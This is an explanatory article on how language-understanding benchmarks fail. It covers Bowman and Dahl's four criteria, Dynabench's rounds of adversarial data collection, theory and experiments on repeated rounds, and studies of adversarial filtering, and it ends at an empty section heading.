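# Bowman and Dahl's Criteria for Language Understanding Benchmarks, and Dynabench

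## Saturated benchmarks and Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

In natural language processing, a task is a skill that researchers want a computer system to show, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. A benchmark is a dataset and scoring rule meant to measure performance on a task. The Cosmos benchmark, for instance, consists of English personal stories with multiple-choice questions about them, and a system's score is the share of questions it gets right. Researchers can measure a skill only through a benchmark, so their beliefs about progress depend on how well the benchmark matches the task.

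In June 2021, two papers at the same conference argued that language understanding benchmarks had become poor measures of ability, but they disagreed about what to do. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo et al., 2021) presented a web platform on which people write examples to fool a current model. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) objected that selecting examples on which models fail does not fix the problems with benchmarks, and proposed four criteria that a good benchmark should meet. Bowman and Dahl were responding to the Dynabench website, which had launched in September 2020 and whose documentation already urged researchers to abandon standard benchmarks.

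### High scores and simple failures

Standard benchmarks use IID (independent and identically distributed) evaluation, in which the builders collect one pool of examples and split it into a training set and a test set. A good score shows that a system can handle new examples like those it trained on. It doesn't establish that the system has the skill the benchmark is meant to test, and natural language inference (NLI) illustrates why.

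In NLI a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A system can get this right without working out who paid whom, by answering "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 examples that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it in the training data of MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, so the shortcut is right about 89% of the time when it applies. Accidental patterns like this are called annotation artifacts. Another is the word "not", which appears so often in contradiction examples that a model can use it to predict that label. An IID test set contains the same artifacts in roughly the same proportions, so using them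 raises a system's score.

McCoy and colleagues then built a test from sentence pairs that show whether a model relies on the shortcuts or has the skill. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a language model from Google that was then among the best. All four did well on MultiNLI's own test set. On the pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

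Leaderboard scores were meanwhile climbing fast. GLUE averages a system's scores on nine language understanding tasks. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the top score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and that people paid to do the tasks averaged 87.1. By early July the best system had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder successor. To build it, Wang and colleagues asked the research community for new tasks, received about 30 proposals, and filtered out those that BERT already did well on or that people could not do without long training. The final set had eight tasks, two of them from GLUE. Less than two years later, Bowman and Dahl judged all eight to be effectively saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too near the ceiling to distinguish between them on the benchmark.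 On SQuAD 2, a popular reading-comprehension benchmark, systems had long since outscored the human annotators.

"Human level" is a rough standard here, though. Nangia and Bowman's annotators were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative in the paper's title. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that the human score for one SuperGLUE task, recognizing textual entailment (a two-way form of NLI), comes from a majority vote of five workers on 100 test items. A score of about 94% on 100 items has a margin of error of nearly five points either way.

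McCoy and colleagues tested the base version of BERT, which was not the system at the top of the leaderboards in 2021. Their result proves that a system can score well on MultiNLI while lacking a basic part of the skill, but not that every later leader had the same fault. Kiela and colleagues list many other failures of this kind, including question-answering models that go wrong when someone adds a relevant sentence to the passage. Bowman and Dahl's practical concern is that systems plainly have room to improve, but nobody can expect to measure the improvement with the existing benchmarks. Specialists can then pick whichever one-off evaluation makes their system look good, and newcomers have no accepted way to show that an idea works.

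Bowman and Dahl's four criteria serve the scientific aim of building systems that reliably understand everyday text for a given task, language variety and subject area. The criteria leave out efficiency in computing and data. They also leave out few-shot learning, where researchers make a task harder by training on only a small part of the available examples, because someone who wants excellent performance will usually be willing to collect the data. Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark for any difficult, broad task met all four.

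### Validity

A better score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. This is validity, and Bowman and Dahl give three minimum requirements for it:

- The test data should reflect the full range of words and constructions that people use in the relevant setting and language variety.
- The test should have some plausible way of checking every language-related behavior that the task calls for.
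- The data should be free enough of artifacts that a system cannot get near human scores by any other means than those behaviors.

If a benchmark met all three, a clear gain on it would carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task in the same domain. But Bowman and Dahl know of no simple test for validity, and say that nobody can prove in general that a concrete benchmark measures an abstract skill. The requirements can therefore rule a benchmark out but not certify it.

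There is also no easy source of valid examples. Naturally occurring text is appealing because nobody has skewed it, but many tasks need two related texts, like a premise and a hypothesis, and people rarely write such pairs on their own. The Natural Questions benchmark uses questions that people put to a search engine, but users ask a search engine only what they think it can answer. Ordinary prose supplies plenty of examples for tasks that need just one text, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. However, many of these examples require knowledge of the world, which makes it hard to isolate the language skill that researchers want to test.

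Experts could write the examples instead. Besides being laborious, this would give researchers detailed control over the data used to evaluate their own systems, and they would tend to write about the phenomena they already study. Bowman and Dahl think this is fine for a diagnostic set that looks for one type of failure, but harmful in a broad benchmark meant to guide the field's future work.

That leaves crowdsourcing, in which non-experts write examples from simple guidelines. It is cheap and avoids the experts' preoccupations, but the workers produce a lot of repetitive, easy cases. McCoy and colleagues suspected that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would make their shortcuts attractive to a model. (Bowman and Dahl also reject a further source, the failures of an existing model, because such a selection can drop skills that the model already has.)

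They propose mixing the last two sources. Experts can add examples to a crowdsourced test set where they see gaps or artifacts, or step in while the workers are writing. The builders of OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset, tried the second approach on a small scale and improved the data by paying bonuses for examples that avoided overused words and constructions. Later experiments were less encouraging. Bowman, in slides also titled *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, reports that reviewing the incoming data in rounds made it easy to remove a particular artifact, but that getting models to generalize to other kinds of data was harder. Strict qualifications and frequent feedback helped, while live chat with the annotators did not, and feedback from other annotators could not replace expert time.

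### Reliable annotation

The labels in a test set should be correct, and Bowman and Dahl distinguish three ways they can go wrong. An annotator may be careless, the guidelines may be too vague to settle the case, or competent people may have good reasons to read the same example differently. For example, most speakers of US English would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but pedants and regulators have argued that it does.

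Disagreement of this last kind can produce a false "superhuman" score. The official label on a disputed item is usually the one most annotators chose. A person taking the test gives their own opinion, while a model trained on thousands of labels in effect predicts what the typical annotator would say, which is an easier way to match the official label.

If a fifth of the items in a benchmark are disputed, annotators split 60 to 40 on each, and everyone answers the rest correctly, a single person scores 92% on average. A model that always picks the majority answer scores 100%, although it understands the sentences no better. Taking a majority vote of five people, as the SuperGLUE builders did, raises the human score only to about 94%. A fifth is a realistic share, since Bowman and Dahl cite earlier work in which 20% of the examples across several NLI datasets were significantly ambiguous.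 They also cite a finding that 36% of short-answer annotations in Natural Questions differed significantly from the majority answer.

Having several people label each example removes most careless errors, and careful pilot work fixes vague guidelines. Builders can handle real disagreement in two ways. They can discard the disputed examples, as they would mislabeled ones, but the benchmark may then no longer cover ambiguous language, which people use all the time. With multiple-choice questions, builders can avoid this problem by writing one debatable answer and making the others plainly wrong, so that any sound system should choose the debatable one. Alternatively, builders can keep the disputed examples and change the scoring, either by accepting any answer that trustworthy annotators support or by asking the system to predict how annotators will split. This requires many more judgments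 per example, which makes the next criterion more expensive to meet.

### Statistical power

A benchmark should be able to detect any difference that researchers care about between two systems. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference, and a common minimum is 80%.

When two systems answer the same items, only the items on which exactly one of them is right help to separate them. Let d be the share of such items and Δ the true gap in accuracy. Score an item +1 if only the better system gets it right, −1 if only the other one does, and 0 otherwise. These scores average Δ, and their variance is d − Δ², which is very nearly d when the gap is small. Over n items the standard error of the measured gap is therefore about √(d/n). For significance at the usual 5% level the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, and for that to happen 80% of the time the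 true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger still. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / Δ²

This is a special case, for items scored right or wrong, of a formula that Miller (2024) derives in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If the systems differ on 5% of items and the gap in accuracy is one percentage point, n is 7.84 × 0.05 / 0.0001, or about 3,900. Bowman and Dahl likewise say that a few thousand examples are enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%.

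Bowman and Dahl take their power estimates from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which simulated a two-point gap between systems that disagree on 10% of items. With 2,000 items, the power was nearly 80%, as the formula predicts. With 500 items, it was about 25%, and the significant results overstated the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. One SuperGLUE task has 500 test items and another has 146. GLUE had the same weakness. On MRPC, its paraphrase task, Card and colleagues estimated that a new system would need to win by 1.62 points for a well-powered comparison, but papers claiming a new record had improved on their baselines by 0.63 points on average.

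As systems improve, the differences between them shrink. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes one error in twenty, just as going from 80% to 81% does, and Bowman and Dahl say that detecting the smaller gain takes two orders of magnitude more data. Δ is ten times smaller and the formula divides by its square, which gives a factor of 100 only if d stays constant. But d could not stay at the 5% in the example above, because systems with error rates of 2% and 1.9% can differ on at most 3.9% of items. If d shrinks tenfold along with the error rate, the factor is ten.

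Measurements of d show that the true value is near the lower figure. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. That makes d about 16% at 80% accuracy and about 2% at 98%. An earlier regression by Card and colleagues, fitted to the agreement between ten strong systems on GLUE, implies 12.5% and 1.6% at the same accuracies.

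| Assumption about d | Items to tell 80% from 81% | Items to tell 98% from 98.1% | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 5% (impossible at 98%) | 3,900 | 392,000 | 100 |
| Falls from 5% to 0.5% | 3,900 | 39,000 | 10 |
| p(1 − p), from pairs of language models | 12,500 | 154,000 | 12 |
| Regression on GLUE systems | 9,800 | 125,000 | 13 |

So the hundredfold increase is probably about eight times too large. The practical conclusion is less affected, because the starting number was also too low. On either set of measurements, a benchmark needs well over 100,000 items to still be useful at 98%. Bowman gives the same order of magnitude in the slides. The formula also assumes that items are independent, but reading comprehension questions often share a passage. Miller found that accounting for this dependence could triple the standard error of a model's score, which would take nine times as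 much data to offset.

Making the examples harder is an alternative to adding more of them. At 50% accuracy, removing one error in twenty raises accuracy by 2.5 points, and with d at 25%, a test would need about 3,100 items to detect that gain. But a hard test still needs enough questions. Sida Wang notes that leading tests of AI agents, which carry out long multi-step jobs, often have fewer than 1,000 questions and in one case fewer than 100. Each question yields a single pass or fail however much work went into it, so these tests have to meet the same statistical standard as any other.

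Bowman and Dahl estimate the cost of the large option, a test set of 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each. They assume that each label takes 45 seconds, writing an example takes one minute, workers earn $15 an hour, and 10% of examples are lost to disagreement. They call these assumptions very optimistic. The builders must start with about 556,000 examples to keep 500,000. Labeling them takes about 69,400 hours and writing them another 9,300, for a total of about $1.18 million before platform fees. At the same rates, the 154,000 items in the table would cost about $360,000.

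Public estimates put the cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at more than $10 million, so the field could afford investments of that size. Bowman and Dahl worry that such investments will always be rare and will draw even more effort to the few languages and tasks that already have the most data.

### Social bias

The fourth criterion is that a benchmark should favor a system without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal system that has them. It differs from the first three because a system can understand language well and still reproduce prejudice, as Bowman and Dahl observe that people do, so a benchmark could meet the other criteria and fail this one. They include it because researchers share trained models widely, and a model built for research can quickly end up in a product. Many benchmarks instead favor biased systems, because their text comes from crowdworkers or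 ordinary writing and a system can gain points by copying the stereotypes in it.

Cleaning the data would be the direct solution, but Bowman and Dahl know of no reliable way to do it, and nobody has a complete list of the biases to look for. They give the example of caste in India, where names often signal caste, some managers discriminate by it in hiring, and the law recognizes the problem. The same bias occurs in the United States without legal recognition, and a researcher there could easily miss it. Choosing which groups a test covers can also mean taking a side in a political dispute.

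Bowman and Dahl instead propose that experts write several small test sets alongside the main benchmark, each measuring one specific bias. Every system would be tested on these as well as on the main benchmark. The main score might still reward a biased system, but the bias would be visible next to it, and the maintainers could add new sets as norms change. Winogender, an existing set of this type, checks whether a system's reading of a pronoun depends on gender when gender is irrelevant. T5, a Google model that did very well on SuperGLUE, was far more sensitive to gender on Winogender than people are.

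Getting researchers to publish such numbers is harder than producing them. SuperGLUE required its users to run Winogender before they could see their results on any other task. Most papers that reported SuperGLUE test results, including the T5 paper, still left out the Winogender score. Bowman and Dahl attribute this to incentives, because the score could embarrass the authors and SuperGLUE did not require them to publish it. The omissions are documented, but Bowman and Dahl inferred the motive without asking the authors.

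Bowman and Dahl's suggestions for closing the loophole include firmer norms in peer review, rules at conferences and journals, and even professional licensing. A leaderboard could also release only a single score combining performance and bias, so that nobody could publish the performance result alone. They did not claim to know which institution would enforce these measures.

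## How Dynabench collects examples that fool a model

Researchers at Facebook AI Research and several universities built Dynabench, which opened with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral) and hate speech detection. Data collection for each task proceeds in rounds. A typical round has six steps:

1. The organizers choose an adversary model, usually one of the best available for the task.
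2. An annotator receives a context, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, and in some tasks a target label.
3. The annotator writes an example that the model should get wrong but another person should get right.
4. The platform immediately shows the model's prediction and the probability it gave to each label. The annotator can also see which words influenced the prediction most, and can try again if the model was right.
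5. If the model was wrong, the annotator can explain why their own label is correct and why the model might have failed. Other people then check the label, because the mistake may have been the annotator's.
6. The organizers add the new examples to the task's data, train a stronger model on them, and start the next round with that model.

For example, in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues gave workers a paragraph about the physicist Michael Faraday's family. One worker wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." This follows from the paragraph, but even after 19 earlier rounds, the model answered that it didn't.

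### Adversarial NLI

The NLI task on Dynabench started from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset that Yixin Nie and colleagues had collected in three rounds. Annotators received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a second text that fit the label but that the model would misclassify.

In round 1, the adversary was a single BERT-Large model that Nie and colleagues had trained on MultiNLI and SNLI, another crowdsourced NLI dataset. In rounds 2 and 3, they used a group of models built on RoBERTa-Large, a stronger successor to BERT. They trained these on SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI, and the ANLI data from earlier rounds. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds and from various sources in the third.

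Kiela and colleagues report that the best models, which scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI, could not exceed 50% on rounds 2 and 3, where guessing among the three labels would give 33%. The crowdworkers' job also got harder, and in the later rounds fewer than one in ten of their examples were confirmed model errors. Kiela and colleagues expected that finding failures would increasingly require linguists who know how these models behave.

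They began a fourth round when Dynabench launched, using passages from a more diverse set of Wikipedia articles. They also changed the adversary to a pair of models with different architectures, so that the data would depend less on the quirks of one model.

### The validated model error rate

Dynabench's main measurement is the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that other people confirmed, divided by the total number of examples collected. A stronger model should be harder to fool and so have a lower rate. Kiela and colleagues published these figures for the first four tasks in 2021:

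| Task | Possible answers | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Three labels | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | A span of words from the passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment | Three labels | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | Two labels | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" concludes that language processing is "far from solved", but warns against comparing the tasks, because their interfaces and adversary models differ. The annotators also differ, since crowdworkers wrote the question-answering examples, while the hate speech team hired analysts and gave them training and feedback throughout. The definition of an error changes from task to task as well. In question answering, the model fails if its answer shares too few words with the annotator's. A model guessing at random would be wrong half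 the time in hate speech detection, which has two labels, and two thirds of the time in natural language inference, which has three.

The NLI figure also appears to conflict with ANLI's later rounds, where the rate was less than one in ten. Kiela and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the two rates probably have different denominators, perhaps every attempt for one and only the examples kept in the dataset for the other.

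Because the annotators were trying to make the model fail, a 33% error rate does not mean that it would fail on a third of the text it would process in use. Kiela and colleagues chose this setting deliberately. They argue that the worst case is much more interesting than average performance, which IID evaluation measures, because people will rely on these systems in critical settings where the systems interact with humans. The argument is strongest for hate speech detection, where some users will try to get past the filter. Even there, the error rate measures how easily a particular group of annotators found failures, and a low rate would not prove that the remaining failures are harmless.

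### Three practical objections

Kiela and colleagues expected the changing data to be the main obstacle to adoption, because a score from round 2 cannot be compared with a score from round 4. They reply that researchers already accept this in WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. WMT issues new test data each time, and nobody compares a 2014 score with a 2016 one. That reply works when every team enters the current competition, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to measure progress over several years. To make this possible, Kiela and colleagues planned to have researchers upload their models, so that the platform could run old models on new data.

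Annotators may also fixate on one weakness. The next model then improves on that weakness but forgets something it had learned earlier, and the rounds cycle through the same weaknesses. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every round so far and on any good static test set, perhaps giving less weight to older rounds. They compare this to software testing, in which programmers keep their old tests when they write new ones. They expect that if earlier rounds are included, "any model biases will be fixed in the limit" as annotators continue to exploit them.

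The third problem is cost. The datasets' creators report that writing and validating an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. Many attempts fail to fool the model, and the cost should rise as models get stronger. In an earlier question-answering project, *Beat the AI*, annotators took longer to produce each valid example when the adversary model was better. Kiela and colleagues call the extra expense a bet that adversarial examples are worth more, in part because the benchmark may last longer.

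They leave out a statistical argument in their favor. By the formula in the previous section, detecting the removal of one error in twenty takes about 3,100 items when accuracy is 50%, and about 154,000 when it is 98%. The hard test would cost about $3,100 at ANLI's price per item, and the easy one about $99,000 at MultiNLI's. The saving lasts only while models' accuracy on the test stays low, and it is useful only if the hard examples measure the right skill.

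### A theory of repeated rounds

The hate speech task gave early evidence that repeated rounds help. Over four rounds the model became harder to fool, and the final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. But the project did not train a model on the same amount of ordinary data for comparison, and four rounds are too few to show the long-term effect.

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies mathematically what happens over many rounds of data collection. It assumes a fixed population of examples that matter, all of which some classifier could get right. Model builders can reach an error rate of at most ε on any data they train on, but cannot be sure of doing better. Annotators find all the errors of the current model. Each new model is trained on equal parts of the original data and the errors of every earlier model. The final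 system takes a majority vote of all the models.

With ε equal to zero, three rounds would be enough. Each model would get all the earlier models' errors right, so no two models would ever fail on the same example, and the vote would always be correct. For a positive ε, assume for simplicity that the original data match the population. The proof then goes as follows:

- Model 1 is wrong on at most ε of the population.
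- Model 2 trains on a mixture that is half original data and half errors of model 1. Its error on the whole mixture is at most ε, so its error on either half is at most 2ε. Models 1 and 2 are therefore both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the population.
- Model 3 trains on a mixture with three parts, so its error on any part is at most 3ε. It is wrong together with model 1 on at most ε × 3ε = 3ε², and together with model 2 on at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε².

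The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε² of the population. If ε is 5%, the error falls from 5% to at most 2.75%, and if ε is 1%, it falls to at most 0.11%. When ε is above about 9%, the bound is no better than the guarantee for model 1 alone.

More rounds do not improve this guarantee beyond the order of ε². Each round adds a part to the mixture, so each part counts for less. With 20 parts at round 20, a model with 5% error overall could be wrong on one entire part, possibly the original data. Shirali and colleagues prove that for three or more rounds and any weighting of the data or the votes, there is a case in which the final error is at least ε²/8. In their construction, all the early models fail on the same small set of examples. This set is such a small share of each model's errors that the next model can fail on it too and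 still keep its overall error below ε. Voting doesn't correct these errors because the models agree on the wrong answer.

This is a worst case. For the same ε, another sequence of models could reach zero error, so the theorem does not predict that any particular benchmark will stall. It does undermine the expectation that annotators will necessarily fix every weakness if given unlimited rounds. Shirali and colleagues also found a more complicated design that nests three groups of three rounds and lowers the error bound to the order of ε³, but they doubt that organizers could manage many such layers in practice.

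Wrong or arbitrary labels make things worse. Suppose a share δ of the population has random labels, and δ is larger than ε. No model can predict random labels, so these examples keep turning up among the errors, and annotators keep adding them. Shirali and colleagues prove that these examples make up at least a constant share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. They describe the data as concentrating on mislabeled examples, though the share need not be a majority. Dynabench has people check labels partly to prevent this, but the theory does not include that step. Checking will remove plain mistakes more easily than the disputed examples that concern Bowman and Dahl.

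To see whether bad sequences arise without anyone constructing them, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images in ten classes, and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. They trained a small neural network on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so that a perfect solution existed. They then trained a series of new networks, giving more weight after each round to the examples that earlier networks had missed. They repeated this 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with different random starting points.

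On both datasets, the average error of the majority vote leveled off above zero. Runs in which the vote also made the early networks' shared errors tended to end with a higher error (correlation 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI), which supports the mechanism in the proof. However, the simulations included no newly written examples, and the networks were far smaller than the models on Dynabench. The results show that the process can stall under ordinary training, but not how soon it would stall with human annotators and a large language model.

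### Twenty rounds with human annotators

Wallace and colleagues ran the experiment with people. Twenty full-sized rounds would have been too slow and expensive, so they reduced the task to ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. Workers wrote sentences about these paragraphs, and the model had to decide whether each sentence followed. There were three groups of workers:

- One group wrote examples without a model.
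- One group tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
- One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the data the group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 examples per round, for a total of 11,000. In the two groups with a model, workers earned a bonus for each example confirmed to fool the model. Other workers checked the labels, and an example was kept only if three out of three or four out of five agreed. That left about 7,000 examples per group.

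For the final comparison, Wallace and colleagues trained a separate copy of RoBERTa-Large on each group's data. They tested each copy on about 980 examples that eight researchers had written about the same paragraphs without a model. These examples test the method better than additional adversarial examples would, because they don't favor the groups that had practiced fooling a model.

For the first four rounds, the data written without a model gave the highest accuracy. After 20 rounds, the data written against the retrained model gave the highest, at 84.4%. This was 26% fewer errors than with the data written without a model, which implies that those data gave an accuracy of about 79%. The data written against the unchanging model gave significantly worse results than the data written against the retrained one. People scored 93.2%.

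The adversarial data were more varied and contained fewer artifacts. A model that read only the second sentence, which is not enough to do the task properly, correctly guessed 75.4% of the labels in the data written without a model and 69.7% in the data written against the retrained model. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value because a small number of them improved accuracy more than a large number of ordinary ones.

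The benefit carried over only partly to a different model. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT on the same data, it reached 85.8% with the examples written against the retrained RoBERTa and 83.1% with those written without a model. On other texts, all three versions of RoBERTa did only about as well as the starting model, both on part of MultiNLI and on McCoy and colleagues' shortcut test. The workers' examples had taught the model to handle these ten paragraphs. A similar effort over many more paragraphs might produce a generally better model, but that is a guess.

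The experiment is compatible with the theory, even though accuracy kept rising long after round three. Shirali and colleagues assume unlimited data from the start, whereas each round of the experiment added about 350 usable examples, and more data usually helps. They also don't compare adversarial data with the same amount of ordinary data, as Wallace and colleagues did. The worst-case bound is also very low at these error rates. If ε is roughly the final model's error rate of 15.6%, then ε²/8 is about 0.3%, and a model could improve for a long time before reaching it. The experiment also doesn't show that improvement would continue indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was leveling off, and the final model still made more than twice as many errors as people did.

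### What became of the platform

Facebook extended Dynabench twice in 2021. In May, *Dynaboard* (Facebook AI, 2021) announced a system for evaluating models. Researchers upload a model and the platform runs it in the cloud, so they can compare old and new models on the same data, as Kiela and colleagues had planned. According to the accompanying paper, also titled *Dynaboard*, the system can also measure memory use, processing speed and robustness. In September, Facebook AI (2021) explained how outside researchers could set up their own tasks with a system called Dynatask. The owner of a task chooses its datasets and metrics, submits baseline models, and can upload new contexts to start an adversarial round.

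Facebook later handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for the MLPerf tests of computer hardware. By then the platform had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples. In 2023 it also hosted the leaderboards for DataPerf, a set of competitions in choosing and improving datasets, as Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* describes. MLCommons then merged the two projects into a working group on data-centric machine learning.

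As of July 2025, *Data-centric ML*, the MLCommons working group's web page, listed plans for three new Dynabench tasks a year, one of them possibly on safety. The group was still looking for a sustainable way to fund its research. In September 2026, the MLCommons home page still listed the working group but did not include Dynabench among its 12 benchmarks. MLCommons does not appear to have announced a closure, so Dynabench may survive as a research tool, but it has not become the field's standard way of testing language models.

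## Whether a test made of one model's failures is valid

Dynabench's method is called adversarial collection. In adversarial filtering, builders instead take an existing dataset and remove the examples that a model gets right. Bowman and Dahl call both methods adversarial filtering and object to both because one model's failures determine what the test contains.

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting one model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It isn't necessary, because an ordinary test can separate models if it is valid, well labeled and large enough. Nor is it sufficient, since the failures may not represent the task. The test can miss skills that the adversary, the model whose failures were collected, already has, and it can miss more of them when the adversary is better. If the adversary handles negation well, for example, few sentences with negation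 will enter the test, and a later model that ignores the word "not" will lose almost no points.

### Different errors and better models

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and they never miss the same question. On a test made of the first model's 100 errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%. On a test made of the second model's errors, the scores are reversed. The models are equally accurate, so both results are misleading.

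A better model can also score lower than a worse one. A third model might correct half of the first model's errors and make no new ones. It would be 95% accurate but would score 50% on the test made of the first model's errors, far below the second model, which is 90% accurate.

Real models share many errors, which makes the gaps smaller. But Bowman and Dahl think the method still gives researchers a reason to build models that differ from the adversary without being better. A new model isn't penalized for errors on examples the adversary got right, because those examples never entered the test. A team could exploit this by pretraining its model only on data the adversary never saw. Bowman and Dahl describe this incentive but don't give an example of anyone acting on it.

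### Concentrated labeling errors

Selecting only the items a model fails also raises the share of mislabeled items. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have the wrong label, and a model errs on 5% of the other 980, which is 49 items. If the model gives the true answer to the 20 mislabeled items, the scoring counts those as failures too. Mislabeled items then make up 20 of the 69 selected, or 29%, compared with 2% of the original pool. With a better model that errs on only 1% of the correctly labeled items, about two thirds of the selected items would be mislabeled.

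Dynabench addresses this concern with human validation. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that in round 1 of ANLI, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 29.7% of examples, and other people confirmed 62% of these apparent errors. In rounds 2 and 3, against stronger models, they confirmed only about 49%, so without the checks around half of the apparent failures in those rounds would have been doubtful.

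Validation greatly reduces plain mistakes. If checkers catch 18 of the 20 bad labels in the example above, 2 of the remaining 51 items are wrong, or 4%. Disputed examples are harder to remove. ANLI accepted an example if two checkers agreed with the writer, with a third checker breaking ties. An example could therefore enter the test as a model error even if one of three checkers disagreed with the writer. Shirali and colleagues' theorem about randomly labeled items describes how such examples can build up over many rounds.

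### Filtering with 18 different models

The most extensive test of these objections is *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), by Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman. They studied AFLite, a filtering algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) explains that AFLite is meant to remove examples with annotation artifacts, including artifacts that nobody has noticed.

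AFLite doesn't use the adversary model's answers directly. It removes examples that simple classifiers can solve using the adversary's internal representation of the text. Phang and colleagues adapted the algorithm to filter evaluation data:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data, and use it to convert the other examples into lists of numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier on a random subset of the converted training examples. Have it predict the labels of the remaining training examples and of all the evaluation examples. Repeat this 64 times with different subsets.
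3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of predictions that were correct.
4. Remove every evaluation example that scores 0.75 or more. Remove the most predictable training examples too, with the same threshold but a limit on the number per pass.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the number of removable training examples falls below that limit, or the training set reaches its target size. The surviving evaluation examples form the new test.

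Phang and colleagues used each of 18 models as the adversary, then evaluated separately trained versions of all 18 on every resulting test. They did this for MultiNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA).

Filtering with stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. Filtering removed less of the easy material from the two commonsense datasets, and most models still scored far above chance on them.

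The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary. On the NLI datasets, strong adversaries scrambled the ranking. On the commonsense datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but not in a consistent order. Phang and colleagues point out that this could be noise, because a few items can change a model's rank when every model scores between 35% and 45%. The full MultiNLI set was hardly better at separating the best models, since its top four were within 0.6 points of each other.

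But noise can't explain why the adversaries fell in the ranking. When a model was tested on data filtered with its own pretrained version, it usually fell several places. The weakest models could not fall, and no model rose, whereas random changes would have moved some up.

Filtering also favored examples with disputed labels. Five people had labeled each NLI example, and on the full MultiNLI set 88.5% of their individual labels matched the official one. After filtering with the strongest adversary, only 73.2% did. This share could not have fallen below 60%, because an example needed three votes out of five to enter the dataset. SNLI showed almost the same drop. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. Like Bowman and Dahl, they suggest asking models to predict how annotators' labels will be divided.

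These agreement figures also give a rough human score. The average annotator was slightly behind the best model on the full MultiNLI set (88.5% against 90.8%) and at least 28 points ahead of every model on the filtered one. That lead does not show that people understand the filtered examples that much better, because nobody selected those examples for the annotators' errors. The annotators are in the same position as the second model in the earlier example.

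### Whether filtering removes artifacts

Bowman and Dahl accept that filtering can remove examples that are easy because of trivial artifacts. Ovcharov's *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) suggests that this protection may not extend to stronger models. Ovcharov took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four answers without the question in eight random orders, and removed every item that the model got right at least five times.

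On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Most of the 18 other models that Ovcharov tested stayed near chance after a correction for answer-position bias, so the filter worked against them. It failed against a few of the most capable models, for which a benchmark's validity matters most. Ovcharov filtered out guessable items rather than selecting for failures on the full question, so the result is more relevant to AFLite's purpose than to Dynabench.

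### Weaker evidence on human-written examples

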